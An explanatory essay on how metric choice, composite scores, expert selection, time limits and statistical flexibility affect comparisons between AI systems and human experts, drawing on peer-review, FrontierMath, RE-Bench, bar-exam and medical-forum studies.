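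Even then, researchers have to specify whether the rule applies per 100 criticisms or per review. By total, the human made 544 useful criticisms and 73 wrong ones, while GPT-5.2 made 259 useful and 58 wrong. The human now stays ahead until each wrong criticism cancels out 19 useful ones, and a heavier penalty helps the AI because it made fewer mistakes in total.

### How firm the headline result is

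The paper's abstract leads with the composite, 60.0% against 48.2% (p = 0.009). This difference is still significant after the simplest correction for comparing three AI models with the top-rated human, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. It is not significant if the same correction covers all ten comparisons that Kim and colleagues list, which lowers the threshold to 0.005, though it would be under Holm's method, which is slightly less strict.

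The human's lead over GPT-5.2 on correctness has a weaker p-value, 0.046, but it is probably real. The other two AI models trailed the human by more, and a second analysis, which used individual ratings instead of per-paper averages, gave a p-value below 0.001.

The AI did best on significance, the rating on which the scientists agreed least. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% for whether it was correct and 88.0% for whether the evidence was enough. The composite depends heavily on the significance rating. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between reviewers, so it can't easily explain the AI's lead, but a shared bias among the scientists could. They could tell which criticisms came from AI because these were laid out as a claim with quotations and comments underneath, while the human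 ones were plain paragraphs. Knowing this may have helped or hurt the AI's ratings.

The comparison also depends on whether scores are averaged by paper or by criticism. According to the abstract, all three AI models beat the lowest-rated human on every dimension. On correctness, that human scores 79.1% when every paper counts equally, below all three models, but 86.0% when every criticism counts equally, ahead of Claude (84.6%) and Gemini (82.6%). On evidence, Gemini is marginally behind the same human even when scores are averaged by paper, with 89.5% against 89.7%.

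Kim and colleagues don't say in their methods whether they chose the composite before they had results. In an appendix, they list correctness, significance and evidence as the "primary" metrics, without the composite. Their abstract also omits the one measure on which the top-rated human was ahead. However, they state that lead plainly in the introduction and in a results heading, and they conclude that AI should complement human reviewers and not replace them, which a team looking for a victory for AI would be unlikely to do. They also give a sensible reason for the composite, which is that an author gains little from a trivial or unsupported criticism. None of this establishes when they chose it. Their data support the claim that GPT-5.2 made a larger share of useful criticisms under these instructions, which is narrower than the claim that it was the better reviewer.

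### Ahead on every measure

None of these choices would matter if one side were ahead on every measure. King and Worthington (2026), of Harvard University, claim this for AI in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before they are submitted to journals. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts. They report that it was better "by every measure we could construct", although they had expected it to win in some areas and lose in others.

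Most of the verdicts came from another AI model, GPT-5.5. It compared the two reviews of each manuscript overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. It also rated each review from 0 to 10. It chose the AI review in all 132 pairs on which it reached a consistent verdict, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two pairs, its choice changed when the reviews appeared in the opposite order. Three former journal editors judged ten pairs each and chose the AI review 26 times out of 30.

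When one side is ahead on every reasonable measure, it dominates the other, and choosing the metric after seeing the results can't change the winner. Most disagreements about weights don't matter either, because an AI that is ahead on each quality is also ahead on any weighted average of them, provided that no weight is negative.

Combining several qualities into one verdict doesn't settle every argument, because an all-or-nothing composite is not an average and can favor the side that trails on every separate quality. Suppose an AI and an expert each make ten criticisms. Seven of the AI's are correct, seven are significant and seven have enough evidence, while the expert manages six on each count. If the AI's nine failures fall on nine different criticisms, only one of its ten is good in every respect, while the expert has six such criticisms if all the expert's failures fall on the same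 four. King and Worthington avoid this problem to some extent because they also asked for an overall verdict on each pair.

Their claim depends more on the judge. GPT-5.5 supplied the verdicts in all seven areas, so the areas are not seven independent pieces of evidence. A bias towards AI-style writing could have favoured the AI in all of them. To guard against this, King and Worthington used a judge from a different company than the reviewer's, showed it each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the verdict stayed the same. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their lead among pairs of similar length, and also after the team had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that when the team gave the judge the full manuscript,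 it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

These checks make a preference for AI prose an unlikely explanation, but an AI judge could still be too generous about content. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark in which an AI model applies their three criteria. It gave fully positive ratings to 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, compared with 60.0% from the scientists. The figures are not exactly comparable because GPT-5.2 wrote new reviews for the benchmark, and they don't show how generous the AI judge would have been to human reviewers. Still, a gap of nearly 29 points is a good reason to want human experts as judges.

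The former editors are therefore important to King and Worthington's case. They didn't know that AI had written one review in each pair, and a result of 26 out of 30 is very unlikely to be chance. But there were only three editors, and they hadn't read the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a criticism sounded useful but often not whether it was true. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports other critics' complaint that the editors probably also lacked expertise in the papers' subjects. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study had that expertise and spent about three hours on each paper. They were much less impressed by the AI reviews, but the AI models were older and the human reviewer was chosen as the best of several.

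King and Worthington did test truthfulness separately, by checking the claims in the reviews against the manuscripts. They judged the AI's claims incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) and the human reviewers' claims incorrect in 152 of 956 (15.9%). This is the opposite of Kim and colleagues' result on correctness. A better AI model and weaker human reviewers could both be part of the reason. The human error rate is close to that of the lowest-rated human reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study, 14% of whose criticisms were wrong.

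The two studies also used different standards for calling a claim wrong. King and Worthington counted a claim as an error when the manuscript contradicted it, but not when they couldn't verify it. In the other study, the most common complaint about AI was that it didn't know what a field regards as normal. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, ordinarily keep in-house. A manuscript wouldn't contradict a criticism like that, so King and Worthington's check could easily miss this kind of mistake.

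"Every measure we could construct" covers only the measures the researchers constructed. Erz also relays a complaint that an AI model generated the dimensions of comparison, although Dolan describes them as rapidPeer's own evaluation areas. King and Worthington say they didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved their papers, though improving papers is the purpose of the service. They also didn't measure what would happen if journals switched to AI reviewers on a large scale.

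Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers repeat each other more than human reviewers do. When they paired criticisms of the same paper from two different AI models, the two made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that the human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46% of the same criticisms. Replacing one human reviewer with an AI would reduce variety only slightly, since an AI and a human repeated each other only about 5% of the time, but replacing all of them would reduce it a good deal. An editor can reasonably want variety from a panel of reviewers, so the dominance King and Worthington found probably holds only for single reviews, and only on the qualities they measured.

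### Two journal studies that disagree

Two other studies from 2026 each compared AI and human reviews of the same journal manuscripts, and they reached opposite conclusions. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok used 119 articles from the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight and critical judgement. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors of a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews AI had written. According to King and Worthington's summary, the editors rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

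The AI reviews led on only five of the seven criteria, so an editor who cared mostly about the other two could reasonably prefer the human reviews. An interim analysis of submissions to BMJ journals, presented at the Peer Review Congress, also had mixed results, with AI matching or exceeding human reviewers "on a few key dimensions".

The *BMJ Open* and cardiology studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Measuring how much a review covers will tend to favour people if they write longer and more varied reviews, while rating quality can favour a shorter review with fewer trivial remarks. Both patterns appear in Kim and colleagues' data, where the top-rated human made about twice as many useful criticisms as GPT-5.2, but a smaller share of the human's criticisms were useful. The two journal studies also used different AI models, judges and manuscripts, any of which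 could explain the rest of the disagreement.

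## Which experts, and with how much time and help

In the peer-review study by Kim and colleagues, the AI models beat the lowest-rated human reviewer on correctness, averaged by paper, but lost to the top-rated one, so the result depended on which reviewer they were compared with. Researchers also decide how long the experts work and what they may look up, and either decision can also change the result.

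### Averages, champions and groups

"Human performance" can mean the score of an average member of the public, an average expert, the best of several experts, a team, or a pool of answers that people gave separately. A hospital that wants to improve on its typical doctor needs to compare AI with the average expert. Someone who wonders whether AI can do what no person can needs to compare it with the best expert or with everyone's pooled answers.

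Two common ways of pooling experts' answers can move the human score in opposite directions. In an invented example, three mathematicians work separately, and each has the same independent chance of solving each problem.

| Human baseline | Each solves 30% | Each solves 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Average mathematician | 30% | 70% |
| Problems that at least two of the three solve | 22% | 78% |
| Problems that at least one of the three solves | 66% | 97% |

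An AI that solves half the problems beats the weaker group's average but loses to that group if one correct answer out of three counts as a success. Requiring two correct answers lowers the weaker group's score and raises the stronger group's. Accepting any correct answer can only raise the score, and the rule becomes more lenient with each person added. It also assumes that someone can tell which answer is right.

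Picking the best person also raises the bar, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate if scores follow a bell curve. For the best of *n* people to score *x*, one of them has to score *x* and the other *n* − 1 have to score less. Averaging over all values of *x* gives the expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean:

E(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(*x*) d*x*

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(*x*) is again the share of it below *x*. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general version of this formula that also covers the second-best person, the third-best and so on. For three people the result is 0.85, a higher score than about 80% of experts would get. For 24 people it is about 1.95, higher than about 97% would get. The value for three people also appears in the CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value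 of a Normal order statistic*.

Suppose an AI scores one standard deviation above the average expert, which puts it ahead of 84% of the profession. If a study compares the AI with the best of its experts, the AI would win about 60% of the time with three randomly chosen experts (0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84), but less than 2% of the time with 24.

The best score in a group is partly due to luck. If luck and lasting skill contribute equally to the differences between scores, the top scorer among 24 experts will score on average only about 0.97 standard deviations above the mean on a second test. Choosing the best attempt separately for each task increases the effect of luck, because the resulting "expert" benefits from it on every task and may not be any one person. *TasteVal* does this for its human curve but uses the median of six runs for each AI model, which makes the test harder for the AI.

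### Forty mathematicians and 23 problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025 Epoch AI, which created it, held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to see how well people did on it. About 40 people took part in eight teams of four or five. Some had graduate training in a relevant subject, and others were undergraduates with exceptional mathematical records. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or consult anyone outside the team. Epoch AI compared the teams with o4-mini-medium, an OpenAI model, which had one attempt at each problem.

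| Side | Share of problems solved | Problems out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the teams' usual range | 13% | 3 |
| Average team | 19% | 4.4 |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | 5 |
| Upper end of the teams' usual range | 26% | 6 |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 8 |

The model was about half a problem ahead of the average team, which the analyst sensibly regarded as roughly level, and one problem behind the strongest teams. It solved five problems, each of which at least one team also solved, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five.

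If each team had had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the eight together would have solved about 81% of them. They solved 35%, so the teams mostly succeeded on the same problems, and pooling their results added much less than the invented example suggests. The author still thought 35% was too generous, because it gave people up to eight attempts at a problem and the model only one. The 19% was probably too low, since no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory). The author estimated the human score at between 20% and 30%, a range that includes the model's score.

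AI systems benefit from pooling too. At the end of 2025, the best model scored 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the figure was 87% when counting every problem that at least one model had solved. Comparing that pooled figure with an average programmer would be as lopsided as comparing the pooled result of eight teams with one attempt by o4-mini-medium.

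Some other features of the competition raised the human score and others lowered it. The organisers deliberately helped the participants by choosing problems that suited them. Seven were general problems that a bright undergraduate could attempt, and 16 matched the expertise of the specialists present. Epoch AI wanted to test reasoning, and thought AI was probably already superhuman on the full benchmark, where breadth of knowledge matters more.

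The prize rules may have lowered the human teams' reported percentage. Teams earned two points for each advanced problem, one for each general problem, and an extra point for each subject in which they solved at least one problem. A team competing for the $1,000 first prize had a reason to spend time on hard problems, even if easier ones would have raised the percentage that Epoch AI later reported.

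A team of five also had only 22.5 hours of work between them, or about one hour per problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem on the benchmark takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest ones take days. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. The competition therefore compared AI with mathematicians under time pressure, and the author thought it very possible that people would do substantially better with more time.

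### Adjusting the result for difficulty

The competition had a harder mix of problems than the full FrontierMath benchmark. Of the competition problems, 70% came from the hardest of three tiers, compared with 40% of the benchmark. To estimate how people would do on the whole benchmark, the author weighted the results for each tier by its share of the benchmark. This raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30%, and the share of problems solved by at least one team from 35% to 52%. The author concluded that the most informative human baseline was somewhere between 30% and 50%.

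The author also doubted the adjustment because it gave o4-mini-medium about 37%, while the model had scored 19% on the full benchmark. The author suspected that the competition's easier problems were easier than others in the same tiers.

The small number of problems made this worse. Only three competition problems came from the middle tier, which makes up 40% of the benchmark, so each counted for more than 13 percentage points. The model's five correct answers give 37% under only one split across the tiers, in which two middle-tier problems contribute 27 of those points. If the adjustment inflated the human scores by the same factor as the model's, the human range would fall from 30–52% to about 15–27%. Nobody knows whether it did, so the unadjusted comparison on the 23 problems is safer.

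The author expected AI to clearly exceed the 30–50% range by the end of 2025, but the best score by then was 40.7%. Progress in 2026 was much faster. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the problems in the three tiers. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's new model of the same name scores 97.6% on Tier 4, a separate set of even harder problems.

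The old and new scores are not directly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Before that correction, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% and assumed 10% to be cautious (*Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*). Some of the competition's 23 answers may therefore have been marked wrongly, for the teams or for the model. Even so, the newest models are so far ahead that we would now learn little from a careful human baseline on these problems. OpenAI also reported that Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240, and a test with an answer key can't measure that kind of work.

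### Two hours, eight hours and 32 hours

In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published RE-Bench, which compares AI agents and human experts at different time limits. Wijk and colleagues gave both sides seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as fine-tuning a small language model or making code run faster. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

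The problems are scored in different units, so METR put them on a common scale. Epoch AI explains that 0 is the score of the code everyone starts with and 1 is a baseline set by human experts. That baseline is a strong reference solution, not the average expert's result. Only 24% of the eight-hour human attempts matched or beat it.

| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts |
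| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best AI agent |

The AI agents improved quickly and then slowed down, while people kept improving. Setting the starting code's score to zero affects the "four times" and "twice" figures, but not which side scored higher.

Wijk and colleagues combined separate attempts by keeping the best one, so their 32-hour human result was the best of four eight-hour attempts, and no expert worked on a problem for 32 hours. They could divide an agent's 32 hours into many more attempts, for example 64 of half an hour. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four attempts is expected to be 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 64 about 2.3. The agents therefore had more chances for a lucky run, but the experts still scored higher at 32 hours. One person working for 32 hours might have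 done better or worse than the best of four people who each started from scratch.

Keeping the best attempt makes sense for these problems because the solver can measure how well each one works. A company could run 64 copies of an agent and use the fastest code they produce. This wouldn't work for 64 diagnoses of one patient, because nobody would know which was right until later.

METR could have published only its two-hour result, that AI was four times as good as experts at AI research, or only its 32-hour result, that experts were twice as good as AI. Both claims would have been true, and someone who had already seen the data could have picked either. METR instead published the whole curve, so readers could look up the time limit that matched their own question. The curve still depends on some choices, including how to combine attempts and whether to count hours or money. An hour of an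 agent's work usually costs much less than an hour of an expert's, so comparing them at equal spending would have favoured the agents more.

AI agents can also gain a great deal from extra time. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write useful training tasks for other AI models. The model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes on the same tasks. At the shorter limit it did best on tasks modelled on one test suite, AutomationBench, and at the longer limit on those modelled on another, Terminal-Bench-Science, so any single time limit would have given a misleading picture of what it does well. The extra time let the agent try its drafts on the target model and adjust their difficulty, which it couldn't have worked out by reasoning alone.

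Newer models have overtaken the RE-Bench baseline. At the end of 2024, the best AI score was 0.61, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later it was 1.13, from Gemini 3 Pro, but that score covers only five of the seven problems. The highest possible average on all seven is about 1.82. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's run logs and scores each result as a success or failure, lists success rates of 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 62% for Opus 4.5.

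Neither figure is a curve, so they don't directly show whether people would still lead at 32 hours, though people probably would not on problems like these. *TasteVal*, a more recent test of AI research skill, found no clear evidence that a larger computing budget would put the experts ahead.

Passing a human baseline does not settle every question people use RE-Bench to answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) described the model's overall score as "still substantially below the alert threshold" for dangerous ability in AI research. The threshold is an early warning of severe risk, so it can reasonably be higher than an expert's score. RE-Bench problems are also unusually tidy, with quick feedback and little to coordinate. Epoch AI points out that real AI research involves millions of lines of code, and that a high score does not mean AI can automate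 it.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A percentile is the share of a group that did worse than a certain score, so it depends on the group as well as the score. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) compared the reported score of 298 out of 400 with the scores of several groups.

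| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the essays |
|---|---|---|
| People who took the Illinois exam in February | About 90th | Not given |
| People who took it in July | About 68th | About 48th |
| First-time takers | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The February group is weak because most of its members have already failed the bar exam in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 people were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score on the Uniform Bar Exam's scale was about 264 in a February sitting and 282 in a July one.

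The last row of the table excludes everyone who failed. The two overall estimates for first-time takers, 62% and 48%, are consistent if about 27% of them fail. Of every 100 first-time takers, GPT-4 outscores 62, including the 27 who fail. The other 35 are 48% of the 73 who pass. The same score is therefore higher than most first-time takers' scores but lower than those of slightly more than half of the first-time takers who pass.

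These last estimates are less certain than the July figure. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, so Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and that first-time takers' scores vary as much as those of July takers in general. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers graded its essays. Those researchers reject the re-analysis, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

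OpenAI cited no source for the 90th percentile, and it isn't known whether anyone compared the February and July charts before choosing. The original researchers had mentioned percentiles only in a footnote, which referred to "a recent exam administration". OpenAI described its percentile estimates as conservative, but this one wasn't. The ordinary July group would have been a much better default, and a claim about lawyers should have been based on a comparison with people who passed.

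The two sides also had different help. People take the bar exam without books, while GPT-4 was trained on a huge amount of text, which Martínez compares to taking the exam "open-book". This difference matters little to a client who only wants a correct answer, but it matters more to someone who treats the exam as evidence of legal skill, because examiners assume that a person who has memorised the rules has also learned to use them.

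### Doctors on an internet forum

In 2023 Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT with doctors who answered medical questions on the discussion site Reddit. They gave ChatGPT 195 questions that doctors had already answered and had raters judge both sets of answers. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) reports that the raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors'. The raters judged 45% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'.

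Collins then read the answers. The doctors' averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. When someone listed their symptoms and said they feared pancreatic cancer, the doctor only asked why they thought so. Another person, whose family opposed vaccines, asked where to find information and was told to see a general practitioner who would "sort you out bro". Collins concludes that the human side's weakness is often more striking than the AI's strength.

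The doctors were replying on a public forum, so their answers are poor evidence of how they treat patients in a clinic. But the comparison is the right one for a person who would otherwise post on that forum. Collins makes the related point, in AI's favour, that people who discuss replacing doctors tend to imagine an excellent, kind doctor, when the realistic alternative may be a short reply from a tired one.

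Later studies suggest that the result was real for this group of doctors. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample and again found that the chatbot was rated higher on both quality and empathy. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated replies from Reddit users labelled as physicians against those of two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The physicians' replies got more negative ratings in nine of ten areas, and the two sides were similar in the tenth, the use of references.

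The result was reversed with different doctors and questions. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports that physicians outperformed ChatGPT when both answered real questions about drug treatment, even though the physicians again wrote less, with a median of 77 words against 186.

The raters may have favored the physicians, though. They correctly identified the chatbot's answers 209 times out of 210. In the study of empathy, participants rated answers as more empathetic when they believed a physician had written them, whoever the actual author was. If the raters of the drug advice shared that preference, some of the physicians' lead came from their reputation. The different baseline could still plausibly explain much of the reversal, since answering questions about medicines is closer to a doctor's normal work than posting on a forum.

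### What researchers should report, and what it costs

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) examined 115 human baselines from published AI evaluations. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure the difference between AI and people, even though developers often describe their models as "super-human". They turned their recommendations into a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines.

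A comparison can be flawed in its design, as when the FrontierMath teams lacked some of the necessary specialists. It can also be flawed in how the researchers run it, as when only one side had reference material in the first test of Microsoft's diagnostic system. The reporting can be flawed too, for example when a percentile is given without a source.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is more specific. It asks developers to report the number and background of the participants, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers must also justify summarising the human results with anything other than the mean, or with a different measure from the one they use for the AI. This rule would have required an explanation for comparing the best human attempt with the median AI run, and for the 35% figure in the FrontierMath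 competition, which Epoch AI did explain.

Good human baselines are expensive. RE-Bench took 568 hours of expert work, and extending each of the 71 attempts to 32 hours would have raised the total to 2,272. The FrontierMath competition was much cheaper, at roughly $6,000 in prizes and fees for about 180 hours of work, assuming the prizes went to whole teams, but each participant worked for only 4.5 hours. For tasks that take an expert weeks, even a small baseline could cost more than the rest of the study.

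A baseline can also go out of date before many people have used it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AI as "rapidly" surpassing expert baselines, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months. On FrontierMath, the human result was close to the best AI scores in 2025 but far below them by mid-2026. An organisation that spends months recruiting experts may be comparing them with a model that is no longer in use.

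Cost is a good reason not to demand a large human study for every new model, but it is a weak objection to the reporting rules. Researchers already know how many people took part and how long they had, and reporting this takes almost no effort. *STREAM* also lets developers omit a human baseline if they explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. A rigorous baseline matters most when the AI and human scores are close. When an AI solves 98% of the problems, a more precise estimate of the human score is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

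Researchers who keep the original human answers can also mark them again after correcting the test and compare them with later models on the same questions. Reusing the answers works less well when the questions change, as in forecasting, where some comparisons still rely on expert forecasters' results from 2024. The comparison also becomes less realistic as experts start to use AI in their own work. The FrontierMath teams had to work without AI, so an employer can't use their scores to judge how a mathematician with an AI assistant would compare with the AI alone.

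## Why choosing the measure after the results produces false wins

The measure, the weights in a composite score, the choice of experts and the time limit can each change who wins a comparison between AI and experts. Even when the two sides are equally good, a team that makes these choices after seeing the results can often find a version in which whichever side it favours is ahead. Reporting that version as a win would be a false win. This can happen even if the team is honest and runs only one analysis.

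### One analysis in good faith

Critics of a statistical result often say that the researchers let the data guide their choice of test. According to *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013), researchers tend to hear this as an accusation of "fishing", which means running many tests and reporting the best one. They reply, truthfully, that they ran only one.

A p-value describes what would happen across all the results that chance could have produced. If different results would have led the researchers to a different test, that test affects what the p-value means, even though nobody ran it. Gelman and Loken call these possible choices forking paths, after a story by Jorge Luis Borges.

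One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study by Beall and Tracy, who reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. Beall and Tracy said they set out to test only this hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believe them. But a pattern in red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. In the same year and the same journal, another team with a similar theory compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Each team found a significant result using the days it chose.

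A team comparing AI with doctors can easily choose a metric that suits its results without realizing it. Suppose the team finds that its system detects more dangerous cases than doctors do but is less accurate overall. It reasonably decides that missed dangers matter most, and tests only detection. If the system had instead been more accurate but worse at detection, the team might have decided, just as reasonably, that a fair measure should cover every patient.

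Gelman and Loken describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl, working in good faith, found a large, significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perception task. Before publishing, they repeated the experiment with a large new sample and an analysis fixed in advance. If the first estimate had been right, the repeat had a better than 99% chance of confirming it, but it found no significant link (p = 0.59).

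### What a little flexibility costs

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) estimated how much this freedom matters by simulating thousands of experiments with no true effect. It counted how often a researcher with some flexibility would find a statistically significant effect anyway.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Test two measures (correlated at 0.5) and their average | 9.5% |
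| Add 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Take account of gender, or not | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three groups, or not | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

The first row most closely resembles a comparison between AI and experts, because the average of two measures is a simple composite score. Being able to choose among two measures and their composite after seeing the results is enough to nearly double the rate of false positives.

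In a real experiment, 20 students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. According to their birth dates, those who heard the Beatles song were almost a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.04). Simonsohn (2014) explains in *Posterior-Hacking* that the researchers got this absurd result by checking the data as they came in, dropping one group and picking a convenient variable to adjust for.

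Simmons and colleagues blame unclear rules combined with the wish for a significant result, not malice. In about 30 psychology articles, they found that researchers' cutoffs for discarding reactions as too slow ranged from one second to five. Each cutoff was defensible, so a researcher could choose whichever one produced a significant result and feel justified. To prevent this, they want authors to list every variable they collected, preferably with the word "only", so that readers know the list is complete.

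### How often luck produces a winner

The size of the problem is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a team compares an AI system with experts on *k* measures. The two sides are equally good on all of them, and luck affects each measure independently. If the team tests each measure at the 5% level, each has a 2.5% chance of a significant win for the AI and a 2.5% chance of one for the experts. The AI therefore has no significant win on any measure with probability 0.975ᵏ, and neither side has one with probability 0.95ᵏ. This gives:

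P(at least one significant AI win) = 1 − 0.975ᵏ

P(at least one significant win for either side) = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

Headlines often report only which side was ahead, whether or not the gap was significant. Each measure then works like a coin toss. The AI leads on all *k* measures with probability (½)ᵏ, and the experts do so with the same probability, so the chance that the winner depends on the measure chosen is 1 − 2 × (½)ᵏ.

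Real measures are rarely independent, because a correct answer usually improves several scores at once. If the gaps on *k* measures follow bell curves and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, we can write the AI's lead on measure *i* as *X*ᵢ − *X*₀, where *X*₀ to *X*ₖ are *k* + 1 independent draws from the same bell curve. Any two leads have a correlation of 0.5 because half of each one's variance comes from the shared *X*₀. The AI is ahead on every measure exactly when *X*₀ is the smallest of the *k* + 1 numbers, which has a probability of 1/(*k* + 1). The experts are ahead on every measure when *X*₀ is the largest, which is equally likely. The measures therefore disagree with probability 1 − 2/(*k* + 1).

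| Number of measures | Significant AI win | Significant win for either side | Measures disagree (independent) | Measures disagree (correlated at 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 7% | 14% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 12% | 23% | 94% | 67% |
| 10 | 22% | 40% | 99.8% | 82% |

With five measures, a company looking for a significant AI win has a 12% chance of finding one by luck, almost five times the nominal 2.5%. If it only needs the AI to be ahead on at least one measure, by any margin, its chance is 97% with independent measures and 83% with correlated ones. A professional body that wants the experts to be ahead on at least one measure has the same chances.

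A team that runs only one test can be just as likely to report a false AI win. If it looks at the results on five independent measures and tests only the one with the AI's clearest lead, that test will be significant whenever any of the five would have been, so the chance of a false AI win is again 12%. If the team instead goes through the measures in order of preference and tests the first on which the AI is ahead at all, the chance falls to 4.8%, which is still about twice the nominal rate.

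### Large true gaps

These figures assume that neither side is better. The picture changes quickly when one side has a real lead, which we can express in standard errors, the typical size of the error that luck introduces into a measured gap. If the AI's true lead is *g* standard errors on every measure, luck reverses the result on any one of them with probability Φ(−*g*), where Φ is again the share of the standard bell curve below a given value. For five independent measures:

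P(disagreement) = 1 − Φ(*g*)⁵ − Φ(−*g*)⁵

| True lead on every measure | Chance that five measures disagree about the winner |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| 1 standard error | 58% |
| 2 standard errors | 11% |
| 3 standard errors | 0.7% |

When the true lead is three standard errors, reversals nearly disappear, and correlation between the measures makes them rarer still. Gelman and Loken similarly say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and little measurement error. The standard error shrinks as the number of cases grows, so the same modest lead may be one standard error in a small study and three in a large one.

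Choosing the measure after seeing the results can still exaggerate a real lead. The best of five independent measures overstates the lead by 1.16 standard errors on average, so a true lead of 3 standard errors will typically look like about 4.2.

The table also assumes that the same side is better on every measure. If the AI is truly better at one thing and worse at another, the winner changes with the measure, and a larger study makes this reversal clearer. The peer-review study by Kim and colleagues probably found such a reversal, with GPT-5.2 ahead on the composite and the top-rated human ahead on correctness.

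### Correcting for several measures

The Bonferroni correction, one standard way to allow for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with five measures a result needs a p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05. The chance of any false win for either side is then at most 5%, no matter how the measures are correlated.

A stricter significance level makes a study miss more real differences. If the AI's true lead on a measure is three standard errors, a test at the 0.05 level detects it 85% of the time and a test at the 0.01 level 66% of the time.

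Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni but misses fewer real differences. Researchers sort the five p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first one that is above its threshold. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, only the first is significant under Bonferroni. Under Holm, the second is also significant, because 0.012 is below 0.0125, and the procedure stops at the third, because 0.03 is above 0.0167.

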